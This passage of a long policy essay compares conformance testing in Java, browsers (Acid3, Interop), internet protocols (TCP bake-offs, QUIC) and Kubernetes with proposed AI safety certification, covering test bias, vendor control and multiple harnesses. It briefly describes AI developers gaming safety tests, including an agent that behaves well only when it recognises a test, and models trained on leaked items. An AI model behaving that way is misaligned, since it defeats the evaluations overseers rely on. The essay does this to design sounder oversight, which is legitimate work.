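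In July 2018, when about 80 percent of smart mobile devices ran Android, the European Commission found that Google had abused its dominant position by imposing this condition. It also objected to some of Google's payments to phone makers and to Google's tying of its search app and browser to the Play Store. The total fine was €4.34 billion. In 2022 the EU's General Court threw out the finding on payments and reduced the fine to €4.125 billion. Google appealed again and lost on 2 July 2026, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Google Android* (2026).

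The ruling offers little argument against compatibility tests themselves. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court* (2026) records that the Commission accepted Google's right to impose compatibility requirements on devices that carry its apps. The Commission didn't have to identify which of those requirements harmed competition, because it objected to how Google used them.

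The best evidence of harm concerns Amazon, whose Fire OS was an incompatible version of Android. Six of the largest manufacturers refused to make devices that ran it, telling Amazon they were worried that doing so would clearly breach their agreements with Google. Google replied that Fire OS failed for other reasons, including its lack of the Play Store. The General Court accepted that there could be other reasons, but noted that these also depended on Google's commercial policy, and that the agreements had in any case closed off those manufacturers to Amazon. The case therefore shows that the condition blocked a rival's route to market, but not that Fire OS would have succeeded without it.

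Google's main defence resembled Oracle's. Google said that incompatible versions threatened Android as a whole, and that Android might not have grown so fast without protection from them. Without deciding how harmful fragmentation was, the General Court held that the danger couldn't justify shutting incompatible versions out of the whole market. It said Google could protect its reputation with a milder measure, by forbidding manufacturers to use the names "Google" and "Android" on incompatible devices. The Court of Justice let these findings stand without re-examining the facts, because it hears appeals only on points of law.

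The court preferred the remedy Sun had used in March 1998, when it stopped Microsoft from putting the Java mark on a browser that failed the tests. If only passing products may carry the mark, buyers can tell which products are compatible, and other products can still compete without it.

### What carries over to AI certificates

An open harness would not by itself stop the owner of an AI certificate from using the certificate against competitors. Any company can run Inspect, but a rival that controlled the certificate could still refuse to grant it or attach conditions to it, as Google did with the Play Store. The rules for granting the certificate therefore need as much scrutiny as the code. They should state who may apply and what counts as a pass, and they shouldn't restrict what an applicant does with its other products.

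Limits on use need more care in AI than they did in Java. Assessors who have tested a coding agent only on office computers should say so, and the certificate shouldn't cover the same agent in a hospital, so that buyers know how far the evidence goes. Sun's restriction had no such basis, because the same computer running the same software would have passed the same tests inside a kiosk. A company that objects to a limit on its AI certificate could ask the owner which missing test would remove it, and if no test would, the limit probably serves some purpose other than showing what was tested.

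AI safety tests will probably also have a counterpart to JNI, because their owners will have to add items as new dangers appear. A developer that owned a test would then have regular chances to favour its own model. Microsoft could run Sun's kit on its own computers, and it could argue from a contract and a written specification about whether the new tests were fair. A company that failed an AI safety test might not even see the tests, because SB 813 lets assessors redact trade secrets from the summaries of their methods.

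Much of Sun's power has no equivalent in AI, however. Microsoft needed a licence because its products contained Sun's code, and Apache needed one partly because of the patents. An AI developer needs neither code nor patent rights from the owner of a safety test. The owner's power would have to come from customers, insurers, courts or regulators that insist on its certificate. California doesn't require anyone to hire an assessor, and it can designate several, so none is likely to gain the control Sun had over Java. That could change if large customers or a regulator accepted only one assessor's certificate.

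Sun's interests also matched those of Java's users in a way that an AI developer's might not. Every incompatible version made Java less useful, so Sun had a reason to catch real faults. A developer that owned a safety test would gain whenever a competitor failed it, even if the competitor's model was safe.

Competition law offers some protection against such an owner, but it is slow. The complaint that led to the Android case reached the Commission in March 2013, and the last appeal ended more than thirteen years later. An AI company that lost its certificate because of a rival's unfair terms could go out of business long before a court ruled, so the scheme's rules have to include protection from the start. Oracle's reversal is a reason to make those rules binding on anyone who later buys the scheme.

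## Browsers: whether open test suites are steered by those who write them

Browser makers share tests that anyone can read, run and copy, so none of them can keep the tests from a rival as Sun kept its kit from Apache. But writing tests takes time and expertise, and the browser makers have the most of both, so a few firms may still decide what the tests cover.

A browser turns a page's code into what the user sees. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), a standards body, publishes specifications for much of that code, such as CSS, which controls a page's appearance. When browsers implement a specification differently, web developers have to write extra code for each browser.

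### Acid2 and Acid3

In 2005 the most widely used browser, Internet Explorer, departed from web standards in many places. Håkon Wium Lie, the chief technical officer of its competitor Opera, proposed a public test that would embarrass Microsoft into fixing it. He drafted the test with a colleague, Ian Hickson, and a campaign group called the Web Standards Project released it in April as Acid2. The test was a single web page that displayed a smiling face correctly only if the browser followed the relevant standards.

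Every browser failed at first, including Opera. That October, Safari became the first to pass in an official release. Internet Explorer didn't pass until 2009. A Microsoft manager had called the test a wish list, which was partly true, but web developers wanted most of what was on it.

Hickson had moved to Google by the time he released Acid3 in March 2008. It runs 100 small tests and shows a score out of 100. Van Kesteren explained in *Acid3* (2008) that each item had to be supported by a specification from 2004 or earlier. A reader added that at least one of Firefox, Opera and Safari also had to fail the item. A fault found only in Internet Explorer would therefore not have qualified.

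Hickson held a competition to fill the last 16 items, and several winners worked for Opera or Mozilla, the maker of Firefox. One Opera engineer wrote five items on SVG, a graphics format. Google also had an interest, since it released its own browser, Chrome, six months later. The people writing the test worked for companies whose browsers it would score, though nothing suggests that Hickson chose items to help Chrome.

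In *Teaching to the test* (2008), Baron, a Mozilla developer, looked up how the browsers would have scored in April 2007, before their makers knew the test items. The table compares those scores with later results.

| Browser | Score in about April 2007 | Later score |
|---|---|---|
| Firefox | 52 or 53 | 71 (Firefox 3, June 2008) |
| Opera | 46 | 100 (test build, March 2008) |
| Safari | 39 | 100 (test build, March 2008) |
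| Internet Explorer | 12 | 20 (version 8, March 2009) |

Firefox led before anyone could prepare for the test and fell well behind afterwards. Baron thought the earlier scores better reflected each team's long-term commitment to standards. He worked for the company those scores favoured, and the later column compares test builds with finished products, but the change in order still shows how much preparation mattered.

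Hickson had not expected anyone to pass before August, according to the Web Standards Project. Opera and the team behind WebKit, Safari's engine, both announced a score of 100 on 26 March. That day the WebKit team found a mistake in item 79, which required the browser to adjust letter spacing in response to a value that the SVG standard didn't allow. WebKit's *Scenes from an Acid Test* explains that no browser could pass the item without breaking the standard. BetaNews' *Safari for Mac, Opera for Windows both claim 100% on Acid3* reports that Opera had claimed its 100 about 45 minutes before the WebKit team reported the problem. Hickson quickly corrected the item.

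### Obscure features and neglected fixes

The race led programmers to do work they considered pointless. In *Whole-text DOM functionality and Acid3 redux*, Jeff Walden (2010) admitted that he had added two text-handling functions to Firefox's engine only because Acid3 tested them. In an arms race, he wrote, "cost-benefit analysis must be discarded". Web developers had easier ways to do the same thing, and he knew of no browser team that had added the functions because developers wanted them.

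In *Acid Redux*, Meyer (2008) objected that a collection of difficult edge cases from many specifications wasn't a useful test of any of them, and he wanted an exhaustive suite for each standard. WebKit's team supported his objection when it reported passing two SVG animation items with incomplete code that it didn't think fit for a major release. A browser could therefore score 100 even if one of the tested features barely worked.

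The WebKit team also had a good reply to such criticism. *Acid3 Range Exception Test Fixed* argued that many items concerned problems that web developers had to work around every day. Even an item about an odd detail could reveal that a browser lacked a whole feature. Walden himself approved of the items on downloadable fonts and on UTF-16, a way of encoding text, where differences between browsers could create security risks. Baron also saw value in the fixes, because developers can rely on a feature only when all the main browsers support it.

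Both sides were right about different items. Acid3 led several companies to fix things they had neglected, but it also let one editor and his contributors change those companies' priorities. Mozilla resisted and put its next release first.

Some of Acid3's checks later turned out to be wrong or unwanted. In October 2008 a W3C working group kept a draft that made one of them incorrect, and Hickson (2008) removed that check. In September 2011 he and Lie removed many more, including those on SVG fonts and animation. Hickson said in van Kesteren's *Acid3 2011 Update* (2011) that the standards' editors were thinking of simplifying or dropping these features, and that he didn't want Acid3 to hold the editors back.

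Firefox had been stuck at 97 because Mozilla wouldn't add SVG fonts. In *Mythbusting*, the Mozilla engineer Boris Zbarsky said that Opera and WebKit had implemented "basically just enough to pass Acid3". When Hickson dropped the test items, Firefox 4 rose to 100 without a change to the browser. Mozilla had lost points for three years over a feature that the standards' editors were reconsidering.

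### Microsoft's tests for HTML5

Meyer's exhaustive suites needed many more authors, and Microsoft volunteered in March 2010, while it was developing Internet Explorer 9. It submitted 104 tests covering several standards to the W3C and published each browser's pass rate. Outsiders found mistakes within days, and Microsoft's *The Internet Explorer Testcenter welcome page* lists corrections to four tests. Two used a JavaScript shortcut that only Internet Explorer was meant to support, and Firefox passed both once Microsoft removed the shortcut. Internet Explorer had passed the other two only because the tests were wrong.

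All four mistakes helped Internet Explorer against at least one rival, but they don't prove that Microsoft cheated. An engineer who runs a new test in the company's own browser will probably investigate an unexpected failure but may never look into an unexpected pass. Honest authors can therefore produce a biased suite if they check it only against their own product.

More mistakes of this kind emerged in June. In a message quoted in Schiller (2010), Robert O'Callahan of Mozilla said he had examined some of Microsoft's tests for SVG graphics inside HTML pages and found that every one relied on an Internet Explorer bug. The bug left certain blank spaces out of the browser's list of a page's contents, so a browser that correctly included them would fail the tests. Microsoft's Dengler (2010) thanked him and promised to pass the problem on to the test team.

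The bigger dispute came in the autumn, over the W3C's suite for HTML5, a major revision of the language in which people write web pages. By late October the suite had just over 200 tests. Tom's Hardware's *Shocking* reported these pass rates:

| Browser | First published result | Result with a newer build |
|---|---|---|
| Internet Explorer 9 preview | 96 percent | Not applicable |
| Chrome | 88 percent | 89 percent |
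| Firefox | 80 percent | 91 percent |
| Opera | 65 percent | Not reported |
| Safari | 56 percent | Not reported |

The W3C compared Microsoft's newest preview of Internet Explorer with finished versions of Opera and Safari and a beta of Firefox. When it replaced the beta with a newer build, Firefox's gap to Internet Explorer shrank from 16 points to 5. Much of Microsoft's lead over Firefox therefore came from the choice of versions, even though anyone could inspect the tests.

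AppleInsider's *W3C publishes extremely silly HTML5 test results suggesting win for Internet Explorer*, from a news site for Apple users, alleged that Microsoft had essentially written the suite and then aced its own tests. Microsoft said in *HTML5, Using the whole PC* that it had submitted 2,853 tests, but these covered five areas, including JavaScript and SVG, so the total doesn't establish that Microsoft wrote most of the suite. When a reader of the W3C's *How do we test a Web browser?* made a similar accusation about an earlier version of the suite, which had 97 approved tests, the W3C replied that a good fraction came from other people. According to the same exchange, Microsoft and Opera were the only browser makers active in the work. The others could have joined, so Microsoft's influence was partly a result of their absence.

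The suite's main weakness was how little it covered. A count of authors would also miss this, and reviewers couldn't fix it by correcting the tests that had been submitted. Hickson (2010), who was editing the HTML5 specification, estimated that the suite wasn't "even 0.1% complete". The W3C's *HTML5 Testing* (2010) said meaningful results would need tens of thousands of tests. AppleInsider pointed out that the suite had no tests for drag and drop or for storing data in the browser. It also noted that Internet Explorer 9 passed all the SVG tests that Microsoft had written but did badly on the established SVG suite.

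The results table also had simpler faults. Le Hegaret (2010) of the W3C acknowledged that a score of 0 percent sometimes meant nobody had supplied a result. Apple's Stachowiak (2010) objected to the label "Official" on the results, and Le Hegaret changed it. Paul Cotton of Microsoft reasonably answered another complaint by saying that Apple could submit results for a newer Safari. The W3C also added a warning to the page against treating the results as final, but Noyes reports in *No HTML5 crown for IE9 yet, W3C says* that "IE9 Wins" headlines had already spread.

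Engineers from competing companies then looked for a better way to report results. Graham (2011), who worked at Opera, worried that published scores would push contributors to submit only tests that flattered their favourite browser. He suggested showing how many browsers failed each test without naming them. A test that several browsers failed would stand out as possibly faulty, and nobody could use the table in an advertisement. Baron (2011) preferred to report whether a browser passed all the tests for a feature, so that adding 50 easy tests for something a browser already did well would not help its maker.

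### Sputnik and Test262

JavaScript, the main programming language of web pages, also had competing test suites. In June 2009, Google released Sputnik, a suite of more than 5,000 tests that its engineers had originally written for V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. The tests were public, so anyone could run them on any browser. Although Google wrote the tests, Chrome came fourth of five browsers in a blogger's comparison in November 2011, behind Opera, Internet Explorer and Firefox.

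Google later gave the tests to Ecma International, the standards body responsible for JavaScript. Ecma combined them with tests from Microsoft and others in a shared suite named Test262 after the language standard, ECMA-262. Companies that had maintained separate suites could now find one another's mistakes in one place.

Anyone who disputes a test has to argue from the text of the standard. Some of Google's tests, for example, were wrong under the standard's fifth edition because they assumed that a programmer could declare a function inside another statement, such as an "if" statement. Browsers commonly allowed this, but the grammar in that edition didn't.

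If the text is unclear, TC39, the Ecma committee that maintains the language, decides what it means. Browser makers have seats on TC39, which works by consensus, so they regain some influence there. But they have to agree on a meaning that applies to every browser, and that is harder to skew in one company's favour than a single test. TC39 also requires tests for a new feature before the feature enters the standard, so the tests no longer depend on somebody volunteering to write them years later.

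### Web-platform-tests

In 2011 each W3C working group still built its own test suite with its own tools. Quality varied, and the results were hard to combine, according to MobiWebApp (2011), a European project on mobile web applications. The W3C and the browser makers have since brought most of this work together in web-platform-tests, a public collection of tests on the code-sharing site GitHub.

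Anyone can propose a test or a correction to the shared collection, and another person has to review it. Browser makers also copy tests automatically between the collection and their own code. If one Google engineer has approved another's test during work on Chrome, the test can enter the collection without a competitor reviewing it. This saves a lot of time, but it means that a test's presence in the collection doesn't prove that Mozilla or Apple agreed with it. Their engineers may first examine the test when their own browser fails it.

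When that happens, the fault may lie in the browser, the test or the specification. Suppose a specification requires browsers to list a page's images "in order" without defining whether that means their order in the code or on the screen. Two teams could read it differently and each write a test that the other's browser fails. Neither team has made a mistake, so the specification's editor has to choose an order and rewrite the sentence. Acid3 prompted a real case by testing a little-used function for reaching an SVG drawing embedded in a page. In the discussion that followed, according to Walden, people worked out that the function should return the same thing as an existing property.

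Microsoft's *Summarizing common browser tests* explains that a test suite is meant to ensure that a specification is complete and that two products conform to it, which the W3C requires before it recommends a standard. The same tests were later used to rank browsers, but a suite that serves its original purpose well can still produce a misleading ranking.

Engineers at browser companies write most of the tests, often while building the feature being tested. A company that adds many features will therefore write many tests, which will reflect its ideas of what the web needs. This matters less while the tests are used only to find faults. If Google adds 500 tests for a feature only Chrome supports, Safari will fail them, but Apple can ignore the failures. Once somebody includes those tests in a published score, the failures start to put pressure on Apple.

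### Interop and the choice of what counts

Interop is a yearly project in which browser makers agree on the tests that will count towards a public score. The participants are Apple, Google, Microsoft, Mozilla and Igalia, a software consultancy that works on several browsers. The 2026 edition, announced on 12 February, is the sixth, according to Microsoft (2026).

Anyone can suggest a feature for Interop. Mozilla's *Launching Interop 2026* (2026) explains that a feature must be clearly defined in a fairly stable standard and have good test coverage. The group then weighs what web developers want, based on surveys and bug reports, against its members' available engineering time. If a proposal lacks tests or a way to run them, the group may make it an "investigation" to prepare it for a later year, according to Igalia's *Interop 2026 Focus Areas Announced*. The 2026 list has 20 areas, 15 new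 and five carried over from earlier years (daily.dev's *Announcing Interop 2026*).

The companies choose by consensus, so a single member can keep a feature out. They publish the proposals, the final list, the tests and the scores, but hold much of the discussion in private. For 2024, a proposal on the image format JPEG XL drew more public support than any other, but the group left it out without saying who had objected. Google had removed experimental support for the format from Chrome about a year earlier, while Apple had recently added it to Safari. There may have been good technical reasons to wait, since a new image format takes work to maintain and can introduce security holes. But web developers couldn't judge those reasons the way they could judge a disputed test.

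After the group settles the list, the selected tests run automatically throughout the year and a public dashboard shows the pass rates, according to web.dev's *Interop 2026* (2026). A company that finds a fault in a scored test can publicly request a change. The dashboard shows a score for each browser and an overall figure that counts only the tests every browser passes. No company can raise the overall figure much on its own, which partly addresses Graham's worry about advertising.

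Firefox began Interop 2025 with a score of 46 and ended it with 99, according to the Mozilla post quoted in Briefly's *Launching Interop 2026*. The project clearly gets companies to fix things. But the starting score was low partly because the group picks areas where browsers disagree, just as Acid3 favoured items that browsers failed. The final score means that Mozilla had done nearly everything on a list it helped to write, and neither score measures how much of the web Firefox supports.

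### What an AI safety suite could copy

Open review worked for browsers because competitors had the tests, the written standard and a reason to look for mistakes. An AI suite could get some of the same benefit by requiring each item to cite the written rule it tests and by publishing every objection and correction. If a developer showed that an item marks the coding agent as unsafe for deleting a file the user had told it to delete, the suite's owner could correct the item for everyone. To catch mistakes like the ones in Microsoft's tests, the owner should also try each new item on models from several companies before using it, and look as closely at surprising passes as at surprising failures.

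Publishing every test item would do more harm in AI than in browsers, because a model trained on published safety items may be no safer, while a browser team that adds a feature only to pass a test has still added at least part of the feature. If the items have to stay hidden, a panel that includes reviewers from outside the tested companies could examine them in confidence.

Interop's selection rule would be dangerous to copy for AI safety tests. When a browser maker blocks a feature, web developers have to wait for it or work around it. An AI developer with the same veto could keep out a hazard that its model handles badly, and buyers would see a good score with no sign of what was missing. AILuminate's consensus rule already carries some of that risk. Interop's requirement for a stable standard and good tests would also exclude new dangers, because neither exists for them yet.

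Developers could still propose test items and challenge faulty ones, as browser makers do, while the people who would bear the harm chose which hazards to cover. Accident reports from customers, hospitals and insurers could serve the same purpose as Interop's surveys and bug reports. The owner could publish every proposed hazard, with who opposed including it and why, and list the untested ones on the certificate.

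## Internet protocols: whether one official suite is enough

Competitors who share a browser test suite can correct one another's tests, but a mistake that all of them overlook will distort every browser's score. A second suite by other authors might expose it. Network engineers tested two rival families of protocols, the rules by which computers exchange messages, in different ways. The backers of Open Systems Interconnection (OSI) wanted an official test suite for each protocol. The engineers behind TCP/IP, on which today's internet runs, connected their competing programs and tried to make them communicate.

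### Official suites for OSI

OSI was an international effort to let computers from different manufacturers communicate, using protocols arranged in seven layers from the cable up to the application. ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (1994), usually known by its number, 9646, divides the testing into three stages:

1. Test writers produce an "abstract" suite for each protocol, which doesn't depend on any particular test equipment.
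2. A supplier turns the suite into tests that a laboratory can run.
3. The client states which functions its product supports, and the laboratory checks the product against both that statement and the standard, then writes a report.

The writers had their own language, the Tree and Tabular Combined Notation (TTCN), which sets out each test as a tree of possible exchanges. For example, the tester might send a product a request to open a connection. A correct reply passes and an illegal one fails. If the product rejects the request for a permitted reason, the verdict is "inconclusive", because the product broke no rule but the tester did not observe the behaviour being tested. Early TTCN was written in tables that required special editors. Version 3, from 2000, looks more like an ordinary programming language, and engineers use it to test phones and network equipment.

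If every laboratory uses the same suite, buyers can compare the results, and a vendor doesn't have to repeat the tests for each customer. A certification programme needs both. Carpenter (2024) recalled in *Gateway Issue* that this testing became "a whole industry in itself" in Europe.

But ISO/IEC warned that most protocols are too complex to test exhaustively, and that a product can pass the suite and still fail to work with another product. The tests didn't cover performance, reliability or robustness.

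The US government took the warning seriously. From August 1990 its agencies had to follow an OSI profile called GOSIP when they bought new networking products. *GOSIP Conformance and Interoperation Testing and Registration* (Nightingale, 1991) set out NIST's plan to accredit laboratories, assess their test tools and keep public registers of products that passed. It also advised vendors to test their products against a reference product registered by NIST, and then against one another. It explained that conformance failures were likely to be software errors, while products that failed to work together had more often chosen different parameter ranges or optional functions. For example, if the standard lets one product send messages of up to 8,000 bytes and another accept only 2,000, both can pass the suite, but the second can't accept the first's longer messages.

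NIST, then called the National Bureau of Standards, gave rights in the government's test tools to the Corporation for Open Systems, a nonprofit that served vendors, according to History of Computer Communications. The rights were non-exclusive, so the corporation couldn't use them to shut out others the way Sun did with its Java kit.

NIST later replaced the GOSIP standard with a broader one and kept the register only for agencies that still wanted OSI products. TCP/IP had won, but this is weak evidence about testing methods because TCP/IP was also available earlier and cost less to adopt.

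### Points for crashing a rival

When the first TCP/IP programs appeared, the specification was still changing and no official suite existed. The only way to find out whether a program was correct, according to Postel (1987), in *TCP and IP bake off*, was to test it against the others and argue about the results. Four teams tried this in Virginia in December 1978, and six met in California the following month for what they called a bake-off. A third round took place over the network in April 1980, with this scoring scheme:

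| Division | Achievement | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Featherweight | Connect to yourself, exchange data, close without crashing, repeat, and do it all through the testing gateway | 10 in all |
| Middleweight | Do the same with another team's program | 20 for each other program |
| Heavyweight | Handle several connections, urgent data, sequence number wraparound, or a "Kamikaze" packet | 10 each |
| Heavyweight | Crash an opponent with legal messages | 30 |
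| Heavyweight | Crash an opponent with illegal messages | 20 |
| Heavyweight | Show that an opponent's checksum test is faulty or disabled | 10 |
| Host and gateway | Split packets and reassemble them | 25 |
| Host and gateway | Use other IP functions, or expose a faulty gateway | 5 to 15 each |
| Bonus | Hold the most simultaneous connections with different programs | 50 |
| Bonus | Have the fewest excuses | 20 |
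| Bonus | Have the best excuse | 10 |

With six programs present, a team could earn 10 points if its program exchanged messages with itself and 100 if it exchanged messages with the other five. The weighting makes sense because a program that put two parts of a message in the wrong order would still read its own messages correctly.

The heavyweight tests covered rare conditions. TCP numbers the bytes it sends, and the count returns to zero after about 4.3 billion. A program can run for months before reaching that point and then fail, so the teams deliberately tested the return to zero. A Kamikaze packet combined as many features as possible in one message, such as opening a connection, marking data as urgent and closing the connection. Teams could also use a "flakeway", a gateway that dropped, damaged or reordered a chosen share of the traffic.

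Postel gave no points to anyone who had switched off the checksum, a number that lets the receiver detect a damaged message. This rule stopped an obvious shortcut, since a program that skipped the check would reject fewer messages. Haverty (2014), who took part in 1979, recalled in *internet-history Digest, Vol 84, Issue 4* that Bill Plummer innocently asked Dave Clark to disable the check for a moment, then crashed Clark's program with a Kamikaze packet.

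A test suite checks only for the failures its writers thought of. At a bake-off, every competitor had a reason to think of new ones, and the illegal messages tested the robustness that OSI's conformance tests left out. But the results depended on who turned up, and in 1980 the teams reported their own scores on the honour system. Such results were good enough for finding faults but wouldn't have justified a certificate.

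The meetings also exposed faults in the specification. According to Haverty, most of the problems in January 1979 came from ambiguities in its wording. Once all six programs agreed, Postel changed the specification to match what they did. In another message, *notable "bakeoffs"* (2014), Haverty called the bake-offs a crucial part of turning TCP into a Defense Department standard.

An official suite can hide an ambiguity in the specification. If the suite's author and the team behind the reference implementation read a vague sentence the same way, the suite will fail anyone who reads it differently, and the sentence may never get fixed. They can also share a mistake, as when Microsoft wrote SVG tests that passed only because of a bug in Internet Explorer. An independent team is more likely to notice such a mistake because its product doesn't contain the same bug.

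But Postel's remedy would be dangerous for AI safety. Engineers can usually choose either of two message formats, as long as everyone uses the same one. If six coding agents all erased shared backups, however, their agreement wouldn't justify rewriting the rule to allow it.

### When two products agree and both are wrong

Programs can work together for years while breaking the standard they share. *Formal specification and testing of QUIC* (McMillan and Zuck, 2019) gives the example of TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic. The standard prescribed how a server should respond when a browser asked for a version the server didn't support. Browsers at the time never asked for future versions, so many server makers didn't test this case properly, and their servers responded incorrectly.

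The fault came to light when newer versions of the protocol arrived. Browser makers worked around it by making browsers retry with an older version if the first attempt failed. Attackers could then force the first attempt to fail and exploit weaknesses in the older version, as in the POODLE attack of 2014. A conformance test that requested a version that did not exist yet would have caught the fault, even though every available browser and server appeared to work.

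### The QUIC interoperability runner

QUIC, a newer protocol that Google introduced and the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) standardised, has a permanent, automated version of the bake-off. Ten QUIC implementations were using this test runner when Seemann and Iyengar described it in *Automating QUIC interoperability testing* (2020).

Each team packages its client, its server or both in a Docker container and adds the container to a public list. The runner tests every client with every server over a simulated network that can reproduce delays and packet loss. IETF's *Automating interoperability testing to improve open standards for the Internet* (2020) counted 13 implementations, of which two offered only a server and one only a client. That makes 12 servers and 11 clients, or 132 pairs for each test, too many to keep testing by hand.

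In a typical test, the runner gives the server randomly generated files, tells the client to download them, and checks that they arrived intact. According to the QUIC Interop Runner's instructions, it also examines a recording of the traffic for some tests. In the "Retry" test, for example, the server must send the client a token and the client must return it. If two products both skipped this step, the files would still transfer, but the products would fail the test. The runner therefore combines interoperability testing with some conformance testing.

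The results appear in a grid, with clients along one side and servers along the other. If one server fails with every client, the fault is probably in the server. If a single pair fails, either product could be wrong, or both could have followed an ambiguous specification, so the developers have to compare the logs. The tests can catch a connection that never opens when many packets get lost, or a transfer that stalls when the client limits how much it will accept. One test checks how a server responds to an unknown QUIC version, much as TLS servers had to handle unknown TLS versions and got it wrong, but the instructions list this test as disabled.

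Nobody issues certificates based on the grid. Participation is voluntary, and although the QUIC Interop Runner updates its results several times a day, its website carries a request for sponsors to help pay for storage and bandwidth. Because there is no certificate, a QUIC developer would gain little from cheating, which explains why the runner identifies each test to the product before it begins. Doing the same would ruin an AI safety test, because a developer could use the information to make its agent behave well only during that test.

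Working groups are also using the method for newer protocols. English (2026), in *MoQ Interop Report*, discusses an automated runner for Media over QUIC.

### Faults that friendly tests miss

Clients and servers usually send each other ordinary messages. To test servers with random but legal messages instead, McMillan and Zuck turned much of the draft QUIC standard into a precise specification that a computer could use to generate them. Their tester acted as the client and checked every reply from the server.

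They found 27 errors in about four weeks of testing. Twelve were crashes, 13 were violations of the standard, and two made the server stall. As far as they knew, no earlier tests had found these errors, though the developers already knew of two. One server leaked the contents of its memory. Another had a counter that would have overflowed and frozen a transfer after 4 gigabytes, like the wraparound problem in the bake-off rules of 1980.

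Ambiguities or contradictions in the draft contributed to four of the errors. In one case, a server crashed because sample code in the draft did not handle a subtraction that went below zero. Comparing that server with another that followed the same sample code might not have revealed the error.

The 2025 paper *An Automated Blackbox Noncompliance Checker for QUIC Server Implementations* presents a tool that looks for deviations from the QUIC standard without a formal model of it, and reports testing the tool on 19 implementations. In July 2025, one of the tool's developers told the IETF's QUIC group that a fault it had found in several products came from the specification, and proposed a change. Another engineer objected that servers would then ignore some valid packets, so people still had to work out how to resolve the problem.

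Even a large number of independent products can share a weakness. In *MAY is not enough! QUIC servers SHOULD skip packet numbers*, Navarre and Bonaventure (2025) tested the 16 servers then available from the interoperability runner. A QUIC client confirms each packet it receives, and the server speeds up if none go missing. A malicious client can trick the server into flooding the network by confirming packets that haven't arrived yet. A server can detect this by leaving random gaps in its packet numbers, since only a cheating client would confirm a packet that the server never sent.

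Eleven of the 16 servers left no gaps, including those from Meta, Microsoft, Alibaba and Mozilla. The client's connection could carry only 5 megabits per second, but Microsoft's server briefly sent data at 1.5 gigabits per second, 300 times as fast. None of the 11 broke the standard, because the IETF group had failed to agree on requiring gaps and made them optional. A perfect conformance suite would have passed all 11 on this point, and so would any number of honest clients.

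### Kubernetes and its trademark

Kubernetes, open-source software that runs programs across many computers, has a single official test suite and a certificate. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), part of the nonprofit Linux Foundation, runs the programme. It began with 32 certified products, according to the Linux Foundation's *Cloud Native Computing Foundation Launches Certified Kubernetes Program*. Two years later, more than 100 vendors offered certified products, according to Container Journal's *More than 100 vendors now provide certified, conformant Kubernetes products*.

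The programme divides control among several groups. Kubernetes (2017) explains that one group of project members defines conformance, another works on the tests, and a third develops the certification policy. The Linux Foundation owns the trademarks. The vendor runs the tests itself, signs CNCF's *Certified Kubernetes Form* to confirm that its product passed, and then submits the results for CNCF to review in public.

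A vendor could cheat by testing a specially prepared copy of its product or by editing the results. The public review may catch incomplete or inconsistent results, but a careful forgery is easier to catch when a customer or competitor runs the same tests on the product the vendor sells. AI buyers could do this only if the test items were published.

CNCF can refuse the mark, since under its terms a product qualifies only once the foundation has accepted its results. Vendors must also recertify each year. CNCF's *conformance programs* describes a public website for products that conform, but buyers can't tell from a list of successes whether CNCF has ever refused or withdrawn the mark. An AI scheme should publish refusals and withdrawals as well, because otherwise buyers can't distinguish a strict reviewer with good applicants from one that accepts everybody.

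One suite is enough for much of what Kubernetes customers need, partly because the vendors start from the same open-source code. But passing it doesn't justify the Linux Foundation's statement that certification "guarantees" that the complete programming interface works as specified. As ISO/IEC had already warned, a test suite can find errors but can't show that none remain.

As with Jakarta EE, passing an open suite doesn't by itself earn the mark. For another programme, CNCF (2025) proposed letting its members use the marks if their products met the technical specifications and they accepted the branding rules and standard terms.

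### Several harnesses for one AI model

A better AI counterpart to a bake-off would keep the model fixed and compare harnesses. Several teams would receive the same written requirement and the same version of the agent, but each would build its own test items, runner and scorer without seeing the others' work. Connecting two AI models would be a poor counterpart, because two coding agents can cooperate smoothly while both delete the customer's files.

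Suppose three teams test the coding agent's file rule with 400 items each and count 2, 5 and 12 failures. The gap between 2 and 5 means little, since two equally strict harnesses would differ by at least that much nearly half the time. They would differ by as much as 2 and 12 only about 1 percent of the time, so that gap deserves an investigation.

The investigators could start by running the third team's items on the first team's runner. If the extra failures disappear, the difference between the runners is probably responsible, perhaps because one of them stops the agent after 20 steps. If the failures remain, the two teams' items or scorers must differ. The third team may have counted temporary files that the agent's installer left outside the user's folder, while the first team ignored them. The rule against altering files outside the folder doesn't make clear whether those files count.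 The scheme owner would have to decide this openly and rewrite the rule, whereas with a single harness, one programmer might have decided it without telling anyone.

The benefit depends on how independent the harnesses are. If each one misses 20 percent of unsafe agents and their errors are unrelated, all three will miss only 0.8 percent (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). But if half of each harness's misses come from a blind spot all three share, about 10 percent of unsafe agents will pass all of them, and a fourth harness with the same blind spot would hardly help.

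Three AI assessors, the UK AI Security Institute, Apollo and METR, write different tests but all build on Inspect, so a bug in its core could affect all three. Harnesses can also share a judge model or a flawed requirement, like QUIC's optional packet gaps. Building three complete runners would waste money that could go into better tests. A scheme could instead keep one main runner and repeat a sample of the items, say 40 of the 400, on a second runner with a different scorer.

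Anthropic and OpenAI did something similar in the summer of 2025, when each ran its own safety tests on the other's public models and published the findings. This tested each company's models with tools their developer hadn't built. But the companies didn't start from a shared requirement, so their findings could differ just because they had measured different things.

More harnesses also give a developer more chances to look for a lenient result, and each one adds a set of hidden items that could leak. The scheme owner would have to publish every result and decide in advance how large a disagreement must be to delay a certificate. Rejecting every agent that fails even one harness would be too harsh. If each of three harnesses wrongly fails 5 percent of safe agents, and their errors are independent, about 14 percent of safe agents would fail at least one.

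California's SB 813 will probably produce several harnesses, but the law doesn't require assessors to test the same system and compare results. Before designating applicants, the state agency could ask them to test the same few agents, including some with known faults, and to explain any differences in their results.

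## Whether published tests are gamed more than secret ones

A second harness can catch the first one's mistakes, but if the items in both are public, developers can prepare for both. Keeping the items secret prevents this, but it also gives developers less idea of what to fix, so secrecy doesn't always lead to safer products.

### When it pays to announce the test

*Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test* (Lazear, 2006) compares school exams to the policing of speeding drivers. If the police announce which roads they will watch, drivers slow down there and speed everywhere else. If the police keep the locations secret, drivers weigh the fine against the small chance of getting caught and may slow down on every road or on none.

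The same reasoning applies to a safety test. Suppose a model has 1,000 harmful behaviours and a certifier can afford to test for 100 of them. Fixing one behaviour costs the developer 1 unit of money, and each failure the certifier finds costs the developer L units in lost sales and delays.

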